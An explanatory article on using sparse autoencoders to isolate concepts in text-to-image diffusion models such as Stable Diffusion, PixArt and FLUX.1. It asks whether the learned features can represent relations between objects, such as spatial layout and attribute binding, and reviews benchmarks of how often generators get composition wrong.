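# Isolating concepts in diffusion models with sparse autoencoders, and whether the features represent relations between concepts

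## Diffusion models, concepts and relations

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by gradually removing noise from an array of random numbers. Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image are well-known examples whose weights anyone can download. Such a model learns from captioned images, without being given a list of things to draw. What it learns about cats, the colour red or the look of a watercolour is encoded in its numerical weights and in the intermediate numbers it computes while generating a picture. Interpretability researchers try to isolate these concepts so that people can detect, strengthen, weaken or remove them.

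Much of this work treats a concept as a single item, such as red, cat or watercolour. A picture also depends on how these items relate to each other. "A red apple beside a blue cup" and "a blue apple beside a red cup" contain the same words but describe different pictures. It is much less settled whether the methods that isolate concepts can also capture that difference.

### From noise to picture

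Developers train the network on images that they have spoiled on purpose. They take a training image $x_0$, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size and mix the two:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 (a nearly clean image) to almost 0 (nearly pure noise) as $t$ rises. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimated and actual noise. FLUX.1 and several other recent generators use flow matching, a variant in which the network estimates a velocity along a path between noise and image, but they generate images with much the same loop.

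That loop starts from pure noise. The sampler, the program that runs the network, passes the noise through the network, removes part of the estimated noise and feeds the slightly cleaner result back in. Each pass is a denoising step. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 steps with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from 2022. It cites earlier work in which coarse structure settles early and detail late, so an animal's position in the frame is probably set in the first steps and the texture of its fur in later ones.

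Most generators run this loop on a compressed version of the image. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 a separate network shrinks a picture of 512 by 512 pixels to a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, and expands the finished grid back into pixels at the end. Samplers also commonly run the generator twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{no prompt}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{no prompt}})$$

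With $w$ above 1 the picture follows the prompt more closely than the plain estimate would make it.

### How the prompt reaches the picture

The text encoder is a separate network that splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. This encoder takes at most 77 tokens, and any text beyond that limit has no effect on the image. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use T5, a larger language model, alongside CLIP, and Qwen-Image uses a large language model as its encoder. A token's vector also depends on other tokens in the prompt, so "bat" can get different vectors in "fruit bat" and "baseball bat".

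In the older designs the text acts on the image through cross-attention. Every image position $i$ produces a query vector $q_i$, every prompt token $j$ produces a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, and the position takes in a weighted sum of the values:

$$\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A position whose query matches the key of "cat" therefore takes in mostly what the "cat" token carries. Several copies of the operation, known as attention heads, run side by side in each layer with different weights. Nothing in the formula depends on the order of the tokens. Word order has an effect only if the token vectors already carry it, so an encoder that drops it gives a prompt and its reversal the same picture.

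Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL use cross-attention inside a U-Net. This network shrinks the grid in stages until each position covers a large part of the picture, then enlarges it again. Shortcuts carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. A diffusion transformer cuts the grid into small patches and passes them all through a stack of similar blocks, without shrinking the grid along the way. In each block, every patch can exchange information with every other.

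Some diffusion transformers, such as PixArt, use cross-attention to text vectors that stay the same from block to block. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image run a text stream and an image stream, each with its own weights, and mix them through joint attention, in which tokens of both kinds attend to one another. The text vectors therefore change between blocks and can pick up information from the partly denoised image. A relation such as "left of" may form in the text stream midway through the generator, so there are more places to look for it in these models.

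### Concepts as directions

At every layer, position and denoising step the network computes a vector, the activation. In the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 each activation has 1,280 numbers. Most work on isolating concepts starts from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such vectors, and that an activation is roughly a sum

$$x\approx f_1d_1+f_2d_2+\dots$$

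where $d_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. If the hypothesis is right, adding more of the "cat" direction should make the picture more catlike.

A generator that can draw thousands of animals, materials, places and styles has too few neurons (the 1,280 numbers) to give each concept its own. It can fit more concepts in by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. Two random directions in 1,280 dimensions have a typical overlap (a dot product, for vectors of length 1) of about 0.03. The dot product of the activation with a concept's direction gives that concept's true strength plus a little interference from every other concept present. With 20 others present at full strength, the interference is typically about 0.13, which is small compared with a signal of 1, but with 500 it would be above 0.6. Superposition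 therefore works as long as only a few concepts are active at any one place and time.

It also explains why single neurons are hard to interpret. Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts, whose directions are 120 degrees apart: cat at (1, 0), bicycle at (−0.5, 0.87) and watercolour at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron goes up for cats and down for both bicycles and watercolours. The second goes up for bicycles and down for watercolours. Neither neuron stands for a single concept, though the three directions are distinct. In a real network the same thing happens with thousands of concepts, so one neuron responds to several unrelated ones. The main tool for recovering the directions is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call each learned unit a feature.

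### Relations, fine distinctions and context

Relations between objects are a harder case than a feature for a single concept such as "cat", and they come in several kinds. *InfiHall-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for errors in generated images, defines three. Attribute binding means that properties such as colour or material appear on the intended objects. A spatial relation is a layout that the prompt states, such as left or right, inside or outside. An action relation holds when the right subject performs the action on the right object. Number also belongs with these, because "three cups" describes a group rather than any single cup.

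*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates binding by contrasting a brown dog and a black cat with a black dog and a brown cat. These prompts are a role swap, a pair with the same words but exchanged roles, like "A left of B" and "B left of A". Actions also have role swaps (a monkey chasing a pig, a pig chasing a monkey), and so do numbers when there are two groups. A list of the concepts in the picture is the same for both members of a pair, so role swaps are the best test for distinguishing a relation from the concepts it relates.

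A set of features can be too coarse to separate similar concepts. A husky and a malamute are both large grey-and-white sled dogs, so a set with a single unit for "sled dog" represents them identically. Scarlet and crimson pose the same difficulty. Benchmarks of composition are little help in testing for this, because their makers tend to exclude such cases. For *Everything in Its Place* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), reviewers replaced unusual words in the prompts with common ones, so "vermilion" became "bright red".

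Context is how a concept depends on what surrounds it. The word "bat" should activate the concept of an animal or of a piece of sports equipment, depending on the rest of the prompt. A model may draw a red stop sign even when the prompt asks for a blue one, because nearly every stop sign in its training photographs is red. A feature for "red" then responds to the sign rather than to any word in the prompt, and someone who knew only the feature's name would misjudge what activated it.

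### Three tests for a relation feature

Suppose a researcher claims that a generator has a feature for "left of". The claim can pass or fail three tests.

A feature passes the reading test if its activation shows whether the relation holds. The activation should be high when one object is left of another and low when it is not, across many pairs of objects, including pairs not used to find the feature. A feature that responds only to cups left of books represents that particular combination. Passing this test is weak evidence by itself, because a feature that responds to the word "left" in the prompt will often pass too.

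The swap test rules out that explanation. When "a cup left of a book" becomes "a book left of a cup", either the feature or its links must change. A general feature for "left of" could rightly stay active in both pictures, as long as its links to "cup" and "book" are swapped. A researcher who looks only at which features are active would miss this swap.

The third test is steering, which changes the strength of the feature during generation. The cup should move to the other side of the book, while the cup itself, the table and the style of the picture stay the same. Many other changes in the picture would suggest that the feature represents more than the relation. A feature can also track a relation that the generator computes but never uses, in which case the first two tests succeed and steering has no effect.

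The tests also apply to other parts of a network. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small generators on pictures of two coloured shapes and found an attention head that linked image positions to relation words. Reading the head's scores for "above" showed that they were highest at the top of the canvas. Removing the head's contribution from the relation words reduced the share of pictures with the right spatial relation from 67% to 33%, while removing other heads had a negligible effect. This shows that the generator needs the head, but turning "above" into "below" on demand, with the shapes intact, is stronger evidence than deletion.

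### How often current generators get composition wrong

Steering a relation requires a generator that can already draw it, and older benchmark scores are misleading about this. GenEval, a widely used benchmark from 2023, no longer separates good generators from each other. When Kamath and colleagues had its images re-judged, human judges rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image correct on 96.7% of prompts, while the benchmark's automatic scorer put it at 82.1%.

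Their replacement has 800 prompts with one to three kinds of object and randomly combined attributes, counts and relations, such as a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo. People marked which parts of each prompt the picture showed correctly. The figures below are percentages correct.

| Generator | Object | Attribute | Count | Position | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 74.1 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 16.0 | 28.9 |
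| FLUX.1-dev | 88.4 | 68.3 | 55.6 | 37.0 | 44.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 60.2 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0 | 91.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 86.7 |

The two strongest generators almost never leave out an object. They get about 30% of counts wrong. They also get 9 to 14% of attributes wrong, many of them by putting the attribute on the wrong object. Gemini gets 30% of positions wrong, and Qwen-Image 40%. Because errors add up over a prompt, the best score for getting every part right was 35.8%. One person judged each image, though in a pilot study three annotators agreed unanimously 91% of the time.

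Generators have improved since. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) tested GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image on scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, again with people judging the images. When the prompt set one condition besides the total number of objects, Gemini met both in 85% of images and GPT-Image-2 in 58%. Gemini's rate was 91 to 98% for conditions on single objects, but 67% for prompts such as "every cube has a sphere behind it", where GPT-Image-2's was 20%. Many of GPT-Image-2's errors were in counting, and its 58% rises to 83% if the total number of objects is ignored. Gemini's rate fell to 48% with three conditions in one prompt and to 20% with six. These rates may overstate GPT-Image-2's errors in ordinary use, because the scenes are artificial, each prompt got one image, and the model ran at its low-quality setting.

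FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image succeeded on fewer than 4% of the single-condition prompts, even after extra training on such scenes. Bad rendering caused some of the failures, since half of Qwen-Image's pictures contained a deformed object. These results don't fairly measure how the two models handle relations in everyday images.

The newest generators still fail on very demanding prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests them on 801 prompts chosen for their difficulty, including one for a picture of 23 dice that add up to 131. Nano Banana Pro, another Google generator, met every requirement in 17.1% of the prompts on quantity and precision and 11.2% of those on space and perspective. GPT-Image-2.5 did so in 13.2% and 18.4%. Because the prompts were chosen to be hard, these results do not show typical error rates. When a language model rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, its quantity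 score rose to 24.3% but its spatial score dropped to 12.5%. Abraham and colleagues also gained almost nothing by describing their conditions at greater length. Unclear wording does not seem to explain why spatial prompts are hard. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) also ranks counting and precise positioning as the weakest skills of the best systems.

The leading commercial systems may not be diffusion models. GPT Image generates pictures piece by piece, as a language model generates text, and Google has not described its design in enough detail to classify it. Researchers can examine the internals of only the open-weight models, and the older of these are much weaker. Wang, Hu and colleagues gave 23 generators prompts of about 60 words and had a vision-language model answer multiple-choice questions about the pictures. On position, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 19.5%, about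 the same as random answers (19.8%). FLUX.1-dev scored 50.0%, and Seed Dream 4.0, the best generator overall, scored 57.2%. Generators with stronger text encoders did better, but they are also newer and mostly larger, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the encoder alone. Older models also struggle with long prompts, and a network may represent a relation that it fails to draw. Even so, a researcher who finds no feature for "left of" in Stable Diffusion 1.5 learns little about whether generators that can position objects correctly have one.

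Abraham and colleagues compared common automatic judges with human judgments. Judges built on vision-language models distinguished correct from incorrect images fairly well for the open generators, whose errors were obvious. They did little better than chance for GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image, because the remaining errors were subtle, such as a reversed relation. A steering experiment on "left of" is meant to produce this kind of reversal, so an automatic score needs a check by eye or by a detector that measures where the objects are.

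## How sparse autoencoders are trained on image generators

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds concept directions without anyone naming the concepts first. Researchers train it on many activations recorded from a generator, whose weights stay fixed. Design choices, such as which layer to record and how to treat image positions, affect whether the features can include a relation like "left of".

### Collecting activations

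To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers usually run the generator on thousands of captions and save one layer's activations. Yeung and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 captions, which took about 11 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. The generator runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once without it, and they kept only the activations from the run with the prompt.

In *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) collected activations from the diffusion transformer PixArt by adding noise to captioned images from a set of 80,000 and passing them through the network. This gives activations at any chosen noise level in one pass, without running the earlier generation steps. Because these images mostly match their captions, they contain few of the mistakes that the network makes and then has to work from during real generation, such as red starting to appear on the wrong object.

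Storing the activations can take a lot of space. For example, a layer with a 16 by 16 grid of positions and 1,280 numbers (channels) at each position produces 256 activation vectors per denoising step, or 12,800 over a 50-step generation. At two bytes per number, that is 33 megabytes for one picture and 1.6 terabytes for 50,000 pictures. Yeung and colleagues recorded a smaller grid of 8 by 8 positions and kept six of the 50 steps, which cut their storage from about 409 to 48 gibibytes.

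Huang and colleagues also tried keeping only a random sixteenth of the positions. Neighbouring patches of sky or grass have similar activations, so most of the discarded data was probably redundant. On 500 held-out images, the cosine similarity between original and rebuilt activations (1 means they point in the same direction) rose from 0.935 to 0.962, while the squared error hardly changed.

### Choosing the site

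Most blocks in these networks add their output to their input, and the running total is called the residual stream. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) explains that an SAE can train on this total, on the update that one layer adds to it, or on the neurons inside a layer.

The bottleneck of a U-Net is its smallest grid. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 it has 8 by 8 positions, each covering 64 by 64 pixels. *CASL* (2026) trains an SAE at a U-Net bottleneck on pictures of faces, and also uses labels to align features with named concepts. Bottleneck vectors summarise large regions, which suits object identity and rough layout. But two small objects side by side can fall into a single position, and then the grid doesn't show which one is on the left. Much of the fine detail also bypasses the bottleneck through the U-Net's skip connections.

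Yeung and colleagues recorded the update of the cross-attention layer in the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The update excludes what earlier layers wrote, and the prompt enters through cross-attention, so features learned from this update should be close to the words of the prompt. The update at each position depends only on that position's query and the prompt tokens, so the rest of the picture can affect it only through information that earlier layers have put into the query. If earlier layers have already determined that the cup goes left of the book, this layer's update may contain no trace of that relation.

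*One-Step is Enough* also uses updates, taken from several attention blocks of SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate an image in one step. These larger blocks include self-attention, in which image positions exchange information, so their updates can directly reflect other parts of the image.

SAEs for diffusion transformers are usually trained on the residual stream. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) does this for FLUX.1, and Huang and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of PixArt's 28 blocks. A vector recorded after block 20 contains everything that the first 20 blocks added and did not later cancel, including information from other patches and from the prompt. It is the fullest record available at one position, so it could include a relation that several blocks computed together. The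 SAE cannot show which block added a component or how the block computed it. Transcoders, sparse networks that predict a layer's output from its input, address the second question. In generators with separate image and text streams, an SAE trained on the image stream also misses any relation stored in the text tokens.

The text encoder runs before there is any image and outputs one vector per token. An SAE trained on these vectors can have a feature for how the encoder represents "left of" in a given prompt. The vectors have no image positions, and they cannot show whether the generator follows the instruction. But checking whether the two prompts of a role swap still differ after encoding requires these vectors, because a difference missing at image positions could have been lost in either the encoder or the generator.

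### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into one score per feature, a rule $S$ sets most of the scores to zero, and the decoder adds up the directions of the features that remain:

$$z=W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}},\qquad f=S(z),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one feature. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's decoder direction $d_i$, and $f_i$ is its activation value. The $b$ terms are learned offsets. The list of values $f$ is called the code. Training adjusts all these weights to reduce the squared error between the activation and its reconstruction:

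$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2$$

In the illustration with 1,280 channels, a fourfold dictionary has 5,120 features, and the encoder and decoder together have about 13 million weights. If the rule keeps the 32 highest scores, each code uses 0.6% of the dictionary, and the codes for one denoising step contain 8,192 non-zero values in place of the original 327,680 numbers.

The sparsity rule makes the directions meaningful. With 5,120 directions in 1,280 dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to rebuild any vector, and the squared error alone doesn't favor any of them. If only 32 directions can be used for each vector, a direction is useful only if it matches a pattern that recurs across many activations, and researchers hope these patterns are concepts.

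Leaving out a large component also increases the squared error more than leaving out a small one. Suppose that "cup" adds a vector of length 10 to an activation, and the difference between "left of" and "right of" adds one of length 1. Leaving out the relation then adds a hundredth as much error as leaving out the cup. An SAE with few features may therefore have none for a relation that the generator represents.

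### Four ways to force sparsity

The oldest of the rules in use is the L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the activation values to the loss:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

*CASL* uses this form of penalty. For a single feature with true strength $a$ and a direction of length 1, training minimises $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, where $f$ is the feature's activation, and the minimum is at $f=a-\lambda/2$. The penalty therefore makes every active feature's activation too low by $\lambda/2$ and sets features weaker than $\lambda/2$ to zero. Researchers have to find a suitable $\lambda$ by trial.

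TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The researcher sets the number of active features directly, so training needs no sparsity penalty. Every position gets the same number of active features, regardless of how much content is there.

BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch of training examples. Yeung and colleagues used batches of 256 with an average of 50 active features per example, so BatchTopK kept the 12,800 highest scores in each batch. An example with a lot in it could use more than 50 features, and a plain one fewer. Because whether a feature stays active depends on the other examples in the batch, practitioners usually replace the rule with a fixed threshold after training.

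JumpReLU gives each feature $i$ its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

$$f_i=\begin{cases}z_i & \text{if } z_i>\theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Scores above the threshold pass through at full strength, and the number of active features varies from position to position. The jump at the threshold makes training harder, because a small change in a threshold usually doesn't change the output. Developers work around this with an approximate gradient and a penalty on the number of active features.

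The table below applies the four rules to made-up scores for four features at two positions, one where a cup meets a book and one in an empty stretch of wall.

| Rule | Cup and book: 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 | Wall: 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| L1, subtracting 0.3 | 2.7, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |
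| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.5, 0.5, 1.0, 0.3 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0.4 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK keeps the same number of features at every position, so it can drop a feature that scores 0.9 at a crowded position and keep one that scores 0.2 on a wall. This matters for relations because a position where objects meet needs features for both objects, their attributes and possibly the relation between them. If the relation's feature has the lowest score, TopK drops it first.

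*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three of the rules (all but BatchTopK) using 150 SAEs trained on the residual streams of two one-step diffusion transformers, at five layers and with five ways of preparing the input. Subtracting the average activation beforehand generally increased the share of features that ever became active. TopK with this preparation gave the largest share of features active in at least 64 different images, enough for a person to see what the images have in common. The comparison did not include relations.

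Some features stop responding early in training. Because they contribute nothing to the reconstruction, training no longer adjusts them and they stay dead. Yeung and colleagues counted a feature as dead after 2,000 examples without activity and added a second loss that trains dead features on the reconstruction error left by the active ones. Huang and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and periodically revived inactive features. A dictionary can also be built without this kind of training. Shabalin and colleagues tested one that used recorded activations as its directions and found it about as interpretable as their SAEs.

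### Positions and pooling

An SAE normally treats each image position as a separate example. *CASL*, for instance, reshapes a grid of height $H$ and width $W$ into $HW$ vectors. The codes then form a map for each feature, showing where in the image the feature is active. If the map for "cup" is bright on the left and the map for "book" is bright on the right, comparing them shows that the cup is to the left of the book, even though no feature represents that relation.

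Pooling replaces each map with a single number, usually the average over all positions, and this discards the layout. Suppose that the activation at position $p$ is a sum of what is there, $c_p$, and where it is, $s_p$. The average over $N$ positions is

$$\frac1N\sum_p x_p=\frac1N\sum_p c_p+\frac1N\sum_p s_p$$

Swapping the cup and the book only changes the order of the $c_p$ terms. Both sums stay the same, so the two pictures have identical pooled vectors. The vectors differ only if the network also adds a component for the combination, such as "cup on the left". Taking the maximum over positions instead of the average has the same weakness.

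Researchers often pool activations when they search for a concept's features. In an earlier version of *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) averaged activations over positions in 1,000 images per concept. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) ranked features by how much their mean activation differed between prompts with and without the concept. These procedures work for a concept like "horse", but they could find no features for a role swap even if the two pictures' feature maps differed clearly.

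An SAE that encodes each position's vector separately can learn a feature for a relation between two distant objects only if the generator has already moved information about one object to the position of the other. Attention can move this information, but an SAE trained on a layer before that happens will not find the relation.

### Activations change over the denoising steps

Activations from early and late steps differ because coarse structure settles before detail. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yeung and colleagues found that activations followed one pattern for roughly the first 10 to 15 of 50 steps, then differed mainly in scale for a much longer stretch. An SAE trained on all steps together may learn features that mark the step instead of the content.

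The features tied to a concept also change during generation. Lei and Yao trained one dictionary for four blocks of SDXL and all 50 steps, then chose the five features most closely tied to each concept at each step. In the earliest of the four blocks, the average overlap with the five chosen at the first step fell from 0.746 to 0.485.

Ordinary image generators produce an image over many denoising steps, and their activations differ from step to step. Some researchers train a separate SAE for each step. Each SAE fits its step well, but feature 200 at one step has no link to feature 200 at the next. Others train one SAE on all steps and ignore the differences. A one-step generator such as SDXL-Turbo avoids the problem.

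*TIDE* gives the SAE the denoising step as an extra input. Before encoding, it rescales and shifts each activation by amounts that depend on the step $t$:

$$x_{\text{mod}}=x\,(1+\text{scale}(t))+\text{shift}(t)$$

A small network computes both amounts. Its starting weights come from the part of PixArt that adjusts activations to the noise level. The rescaled activations from different steps are easier to compare, and an ordinary TopK SAE can encode them. In the earlier version of the paper, the loss also penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring steps.

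With a random sixteenth of the positions, the conditioning reduced the squared error on held-out images by 19%, from 0.0126 to 0.0102. The cosine similarity, already high, rose only from 0.962 to 0.964. These are averages over 28 blocks, and Huang and colleagues give no margins of error. Lei and Yao conditioned differently, by adding an offset to the feature scores that depends on the step and the block. Removing it reduced the overlap between the features chosen from different ranges of steps only from 0.735 to 0.720.

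Yeung and colleagues went further and encoded the whole history of a position at once. Their residualized temporal SAE first removes whatever one moment already predicts about the next. They recorded six moments, ten steps apart, and for each position fitted a linear prediction of the normalised activation $a_i$ from the one before it. They kept only the remainder:

$$r_i=a_i-(W_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i)$$

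Predicting the later activations from earlier ones accounts on its own for 67% of the variance in the last five of the six moments. The SAE receives the first activation and the five remainders, which are the parts the predictions miss, as a single vector of 7,680 numbers. Suppose a necklace appears at the fourth moment and stays. In the raw activations it is present at moments four, five and six, so a feature for it has to cover all three. In the remainders it shows up mainly at moment four, because the predictions for moments five and six already include it.

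The new SAE explained more of the variance in the remainders than an SAE trained on the raw histories (31% against 18%), but less of the variance in the activations themselves (47% against 58%). Its features were also more specific in time, with 64% concentrated on one transition between moments, against 4% for the other SAE. A measure that does not use the fitted predictions gave 59% and 37%, so part of the larger gap comes from evaluating both SAEs with the new method's own measure.

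A test with a known answer is more informative. For 290 pairs of prompts, such as one about a cat and one about a tiger, the researchers switched from the first prompt to the second at one of four moments. A simple classifier predicted the moment from the change in the code. Its accuracy was 45% with the new SAE and 31% with the SAE trained on raw histories, compared with 25% by chance. Separate SAEs for each moment reached 63%, but their features do not extend over time.

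Yeung and colleagues also compared their method with a *TIDE*-style SAE on a diffusion transformer that generates objects from a fixed list of classes. Using five features, the classifier was right 62% of the time with their method and 54% with the *TIDE*-style SAE, where chance is 33%. This lead disappeared when they removed the overall size of the change in the code. Using all features, the classifier was right 80% of the time with their method and 51% with the *TIDE*-style SAE, and the lead remained after the same correction.

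These gains concern when something changes. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers also tried to predict the kind of edit from five features and scored 0.51, where guessing scores 0.50. Even the raw activations scored only 0.57. A temporal SAE could show that a picture changed early, when the layout forms, without showing that two objects were swapped.

### Checking the result

The first check is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

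$$1-\frac{\sum\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation. Scores are comparable only when the data are. Lei and Yao report about 60% for their shared dictionary and 51% for separate SAEs like those of *One-Step is Enough*. The separate SAEs ran in a single denoising step without guidance, so the two percentages describe different activations. A high score can also come from a dictionary in which very few features are active, as Xu and colleagues found.

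A second check is to put the reconstruction back into the generator and evaluate the resulting images. Huang and colleagues did this at four of PixArt's blocks. They measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), and composition with the automatic scores of T2I-CompBench, an earlier benchmark (higher is better).

| Where the SAE replaces activations | FID | Colour binding | Spatial relations |
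|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 7.30 | 0.688 | 0.210 |
| Block 4 | 10.49 | 0.495 | 0.102 |
| Block 10 | 8.92 | 0.607 | 0.133 |
| Block 27 | 7.64 | 0.672 | 0.195 |
| Block 28 (last) | 7.34 | 0.672 | 0.193 |

At block 10 the colour score falls by 12% and the spatial score by 37%. The spatial score falls by a larger percentage than the colour score in all four blocks, which suggests that the part of the activation the SAE fails to reconstruct contains a good deal of the information about layout. The evidence is limited because PixArt's spatial score is low to begin with, there are no margins of error, and in FLUX.1-dev the colour score falls more than the spatial score (10% against 8%).

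By blocks 27 and 28, the network has nearly finished computing the layout for that denoising step, so an error there has little effect on it. The small losses at these blocks therefore don't show that late features represent relations well.

The same test gives mixed results on conditioning. In the main comparison, a plain SAE raised FID by 0.63 and had a spatial score of 0.148, while *TIDE* raised FID by 0.15 and had a spatial score of 0.185. At block 27, however, the plain SAE raised FID by only 0.04 and *TIDE* by 0.34, though *TIDE* still had a slightly higher spatial score.

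Lei and Yao also checked whether repeating the search for a concept's ten features would find the same ones. With a different half of the prompts, about nine of the ten stayed the same. With different starting noise, only about seven did, versus eight to nine for the one-step SAEs. They therefore averaged over several noise samples before choosing features.

### Methods that need no dictionary

Researchers isolated concepts in diffusion models before anyone trained SAEs on them. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) studied generators of faces and a few other subjects. They described a change with a pair of phrases, such as "face" and "smiling face", and trained a shift in the U-Net's bottleneck activations until the change in the picture matched the change in wording, as measured by CLIP. The same shift worked for many different faces. Each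 pair of phrases supervised the training of a single direction, for an attribute that the researchers had named in advance.

*Concept Sliders* (2024), by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, changed the generator's weights instead of its activations. Each slider was a small set of extra weights for one attribute, such as age, and users could adjust its strength. Training a slider required opposing prompts or a few pairs of pictures that differed in the attribute. With picture pairs, sliders could isolate visual qualities that are hard to describe.

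*ConceptAttention* (2025), by Helbling, Meral and colleagues, applies to transformers with joint attention, such as FLUX.1, and needs no training. The user lists some words, and the method adds a token for each. These tokens take in information from the image patches, but the patches take in nothing from them, so the method cannot change the picture. Comparing each patch's attention output with that of each added token gives a map of where each concept is.

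All three methods start from a concept that someone has already named, whereas an SAE can find features that nobody thought to look for. None of the three gives a general representation of a relation. A slider trained on "a cup left of a book" and its reverse might move cups and books, but nothing in its training would make it work for dogs and chairs. The maps from *ConceptAttention*, like an SAE's feature maps, show which object is on the left only when a person compares them.

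An SAE may add little when the desired change is known in advance. Yeung and colleagues edited pictures without an SAE by adding the difference between the average activations of two pictures. At strengths where both methods altered the picture equally, this raised similarity to the new prompt by 0.32, compared with 0.34 for their SAE, a gap well within the margin of error.

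## What a sparse sum of features can express

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation as a sum of features, so its code has no order and doesn't mark which features belong together. How much this matters depends on whether the code covers a whole image or a single position in the image.

### One list for the picture or one for each position

Imagine an SAE with only four features: red, blue, cube and sphere. Each picture has one object on the left and one on the right. The table gives the codes for three pictures, with the feature values in the order red, blue, cube, sphere.

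| Picture | Left position | Right position | Pooled (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube left of blue sphere | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Blue cube left of red sphere | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Blue sphere left of red cube | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The pooled code is the same in all three rows, so pooling loses both the layout and which colour goes with which shape. Multiplying the code's entries doesn't help, because the product of the red and cube entries is 1 in every row. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) makes the same point with a duck and a capybara, whose vectors have the same sum whichever animal is sitting on the other.

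The position codes do separate a red cube with a blue sphere from a blue cube with a red sphere. But when the red cube and the blue sphere trade places, neither code changes, so "left of" is in neither of them. As with the feature maps for the cup and the book, reading the relation means comparing positions, for example by calculating

$$L=\sum_{p\ \text{left of}\ q}\text{cube}_p\times\text{sphere}_q$$

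which is 1 if the cube is left of the sphere and 0 if it is right of it. This multiplies values from different positions, while an SAE only adds directions within one position. An SAE might also learn a feature for a location, such as "left half of the picture". That would help with objects in opposite halves, but not with two objects in the same half.

A real network's summary vector can hold more information than a plain sum of features. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) measured how much more in DINOv2-Large, a network that encodes images but does not generate them. Each image showed 18 objects in six colours and six shapes. Knowing which colours and shapes are present still leaves about 8 billion possible sets of objects, an uncertainty of 32.9 bits. The researchers trained probes, small models that predict from the network's output which objects are in the image,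 and calculated how much of this uncertainty the probes removed.

A linear probe on the network's single summary vector removed 0.8% of it. A probe that multiplied pairs of numbers from the vector removed 37.9%, and a deep network removed 42.4%. A probe that used attention to pick out individual image positions removed 94.1%. The summary vector therefore contains some information about which colour goes with which shape, but a linear probe can read almost none of it. An SAE also computes each feature's score linearly before applying its threshold, so a feature for "red square" on this vector could hardly do better than the linear probe.

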